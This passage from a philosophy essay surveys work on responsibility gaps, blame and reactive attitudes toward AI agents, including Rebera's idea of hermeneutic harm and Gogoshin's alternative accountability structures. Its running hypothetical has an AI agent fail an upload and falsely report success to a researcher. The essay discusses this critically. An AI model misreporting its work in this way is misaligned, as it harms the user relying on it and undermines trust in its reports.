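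Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI creates responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody is responsible, but argues that they are neither new nor worse than the cases people already live with. Sceptics have long doubted that anyone deserves blame in the deepest sense, and blame itself does harm. Gogoshin thinks the important moral questions about AI concern how people and machines make moral decisions, and the people and agendas behind the technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, similarly trace the dispute to an old disagreement about how much the reactive attitudes matter to responsibility. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about preventing harm can close most of the gap with safety rules and compensation, but someone who agrees with Strawson that the reactive attitudes are central to responsibility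 will think these measures leave something out.

Blaming machines might also affect how people treat each other. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, point out that many voice assistants have female voices and do work associated with women, and that journalists have called a faulty Alexa "hysterical". In one experiment they cite, men preferred apologetic assistants with female voices to those with male voices, and interrupted assistants more often than women did. Stedtler and Leventi worry that habits like these will carry over to how people treat women, and there is some evidence that the way people treat robots influences how they treat people afterwards. If so, scolding machines could be poor practice for dealing with people, especially because someone who scolds a machine that apologises for everything never learns from it that she was unfair.

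### Victims who can't settle their anger

In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, Rebera (2024) considers blame from the victim's perspective. People make sense of a harm partly by adjusting their reactive attitudes as they learn more about who did it and why. If you learn that the man who knocked you down was having a seizure, your anger gives way to concern, but if he did it for a bet, you stay angry and know why. AI agents can disrupt this process because a victim may learn a great deal about a system without learning whether she should stay angry. Rebera calls the result hermeneutic harm, which adds to the original harm and can occur whether or not responsibility gaps exist.

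The researcher could easily find herself in this position. She might learn that the funder's website had displayed no false confirmation, that the agent's records showed the failed upload, and that the agent reported success anyway. If the agent were a human assistant, she would know that he had lied to her and could ask him why. With an AI agent, she would still have to ask whether it internally represented the report as false, whether it has a will that could disregard her, and whether it could have told her the truth. Philosophers disagree about some of these questions, and researchers don't yet know how to answer others.

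The two simplest pieces of advice don't help her much. If she follows Tollon and takes the objective attitude, she has a reason to stop being angry, but as Tollon says, judging an emotion unfitting doesn't make it go away. If she blames the agent because blame is useful, nothing ends the blame. Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilty or receive forgiveness, and that blaming them would therefore create a "blame vacuum", in which people don't get the resolution they want.

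Gogoshin proposes to deal with this through "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take over the obligations of wrongdoers who can't meet them. People already need these when the wrongdoer is severely ill or can't afford to compensate anyone, and the same institutions could serve people harmed by machines. For the researcher, this might mean an office obliged to investigate her complaint, show her the agent's records, ask the funder for an extension and later tell her what had changed.

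It would also help if someone from the developer spoke to the researcher, even if the company had done nothing wrong. Tollon recalls Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would expect him to feel terrible and perhaps to visit the parents. A company whose agent has deceived someone is in a somewhat similar position, and it usually has more control over its product than the driver had over the child. The parents wouldn't learn from such a visit whom to be angry with, and neither would the researcher. But she could describe how the false report harmed her to a person able to understand it, which she can't be sure she has done by writing to the agent.
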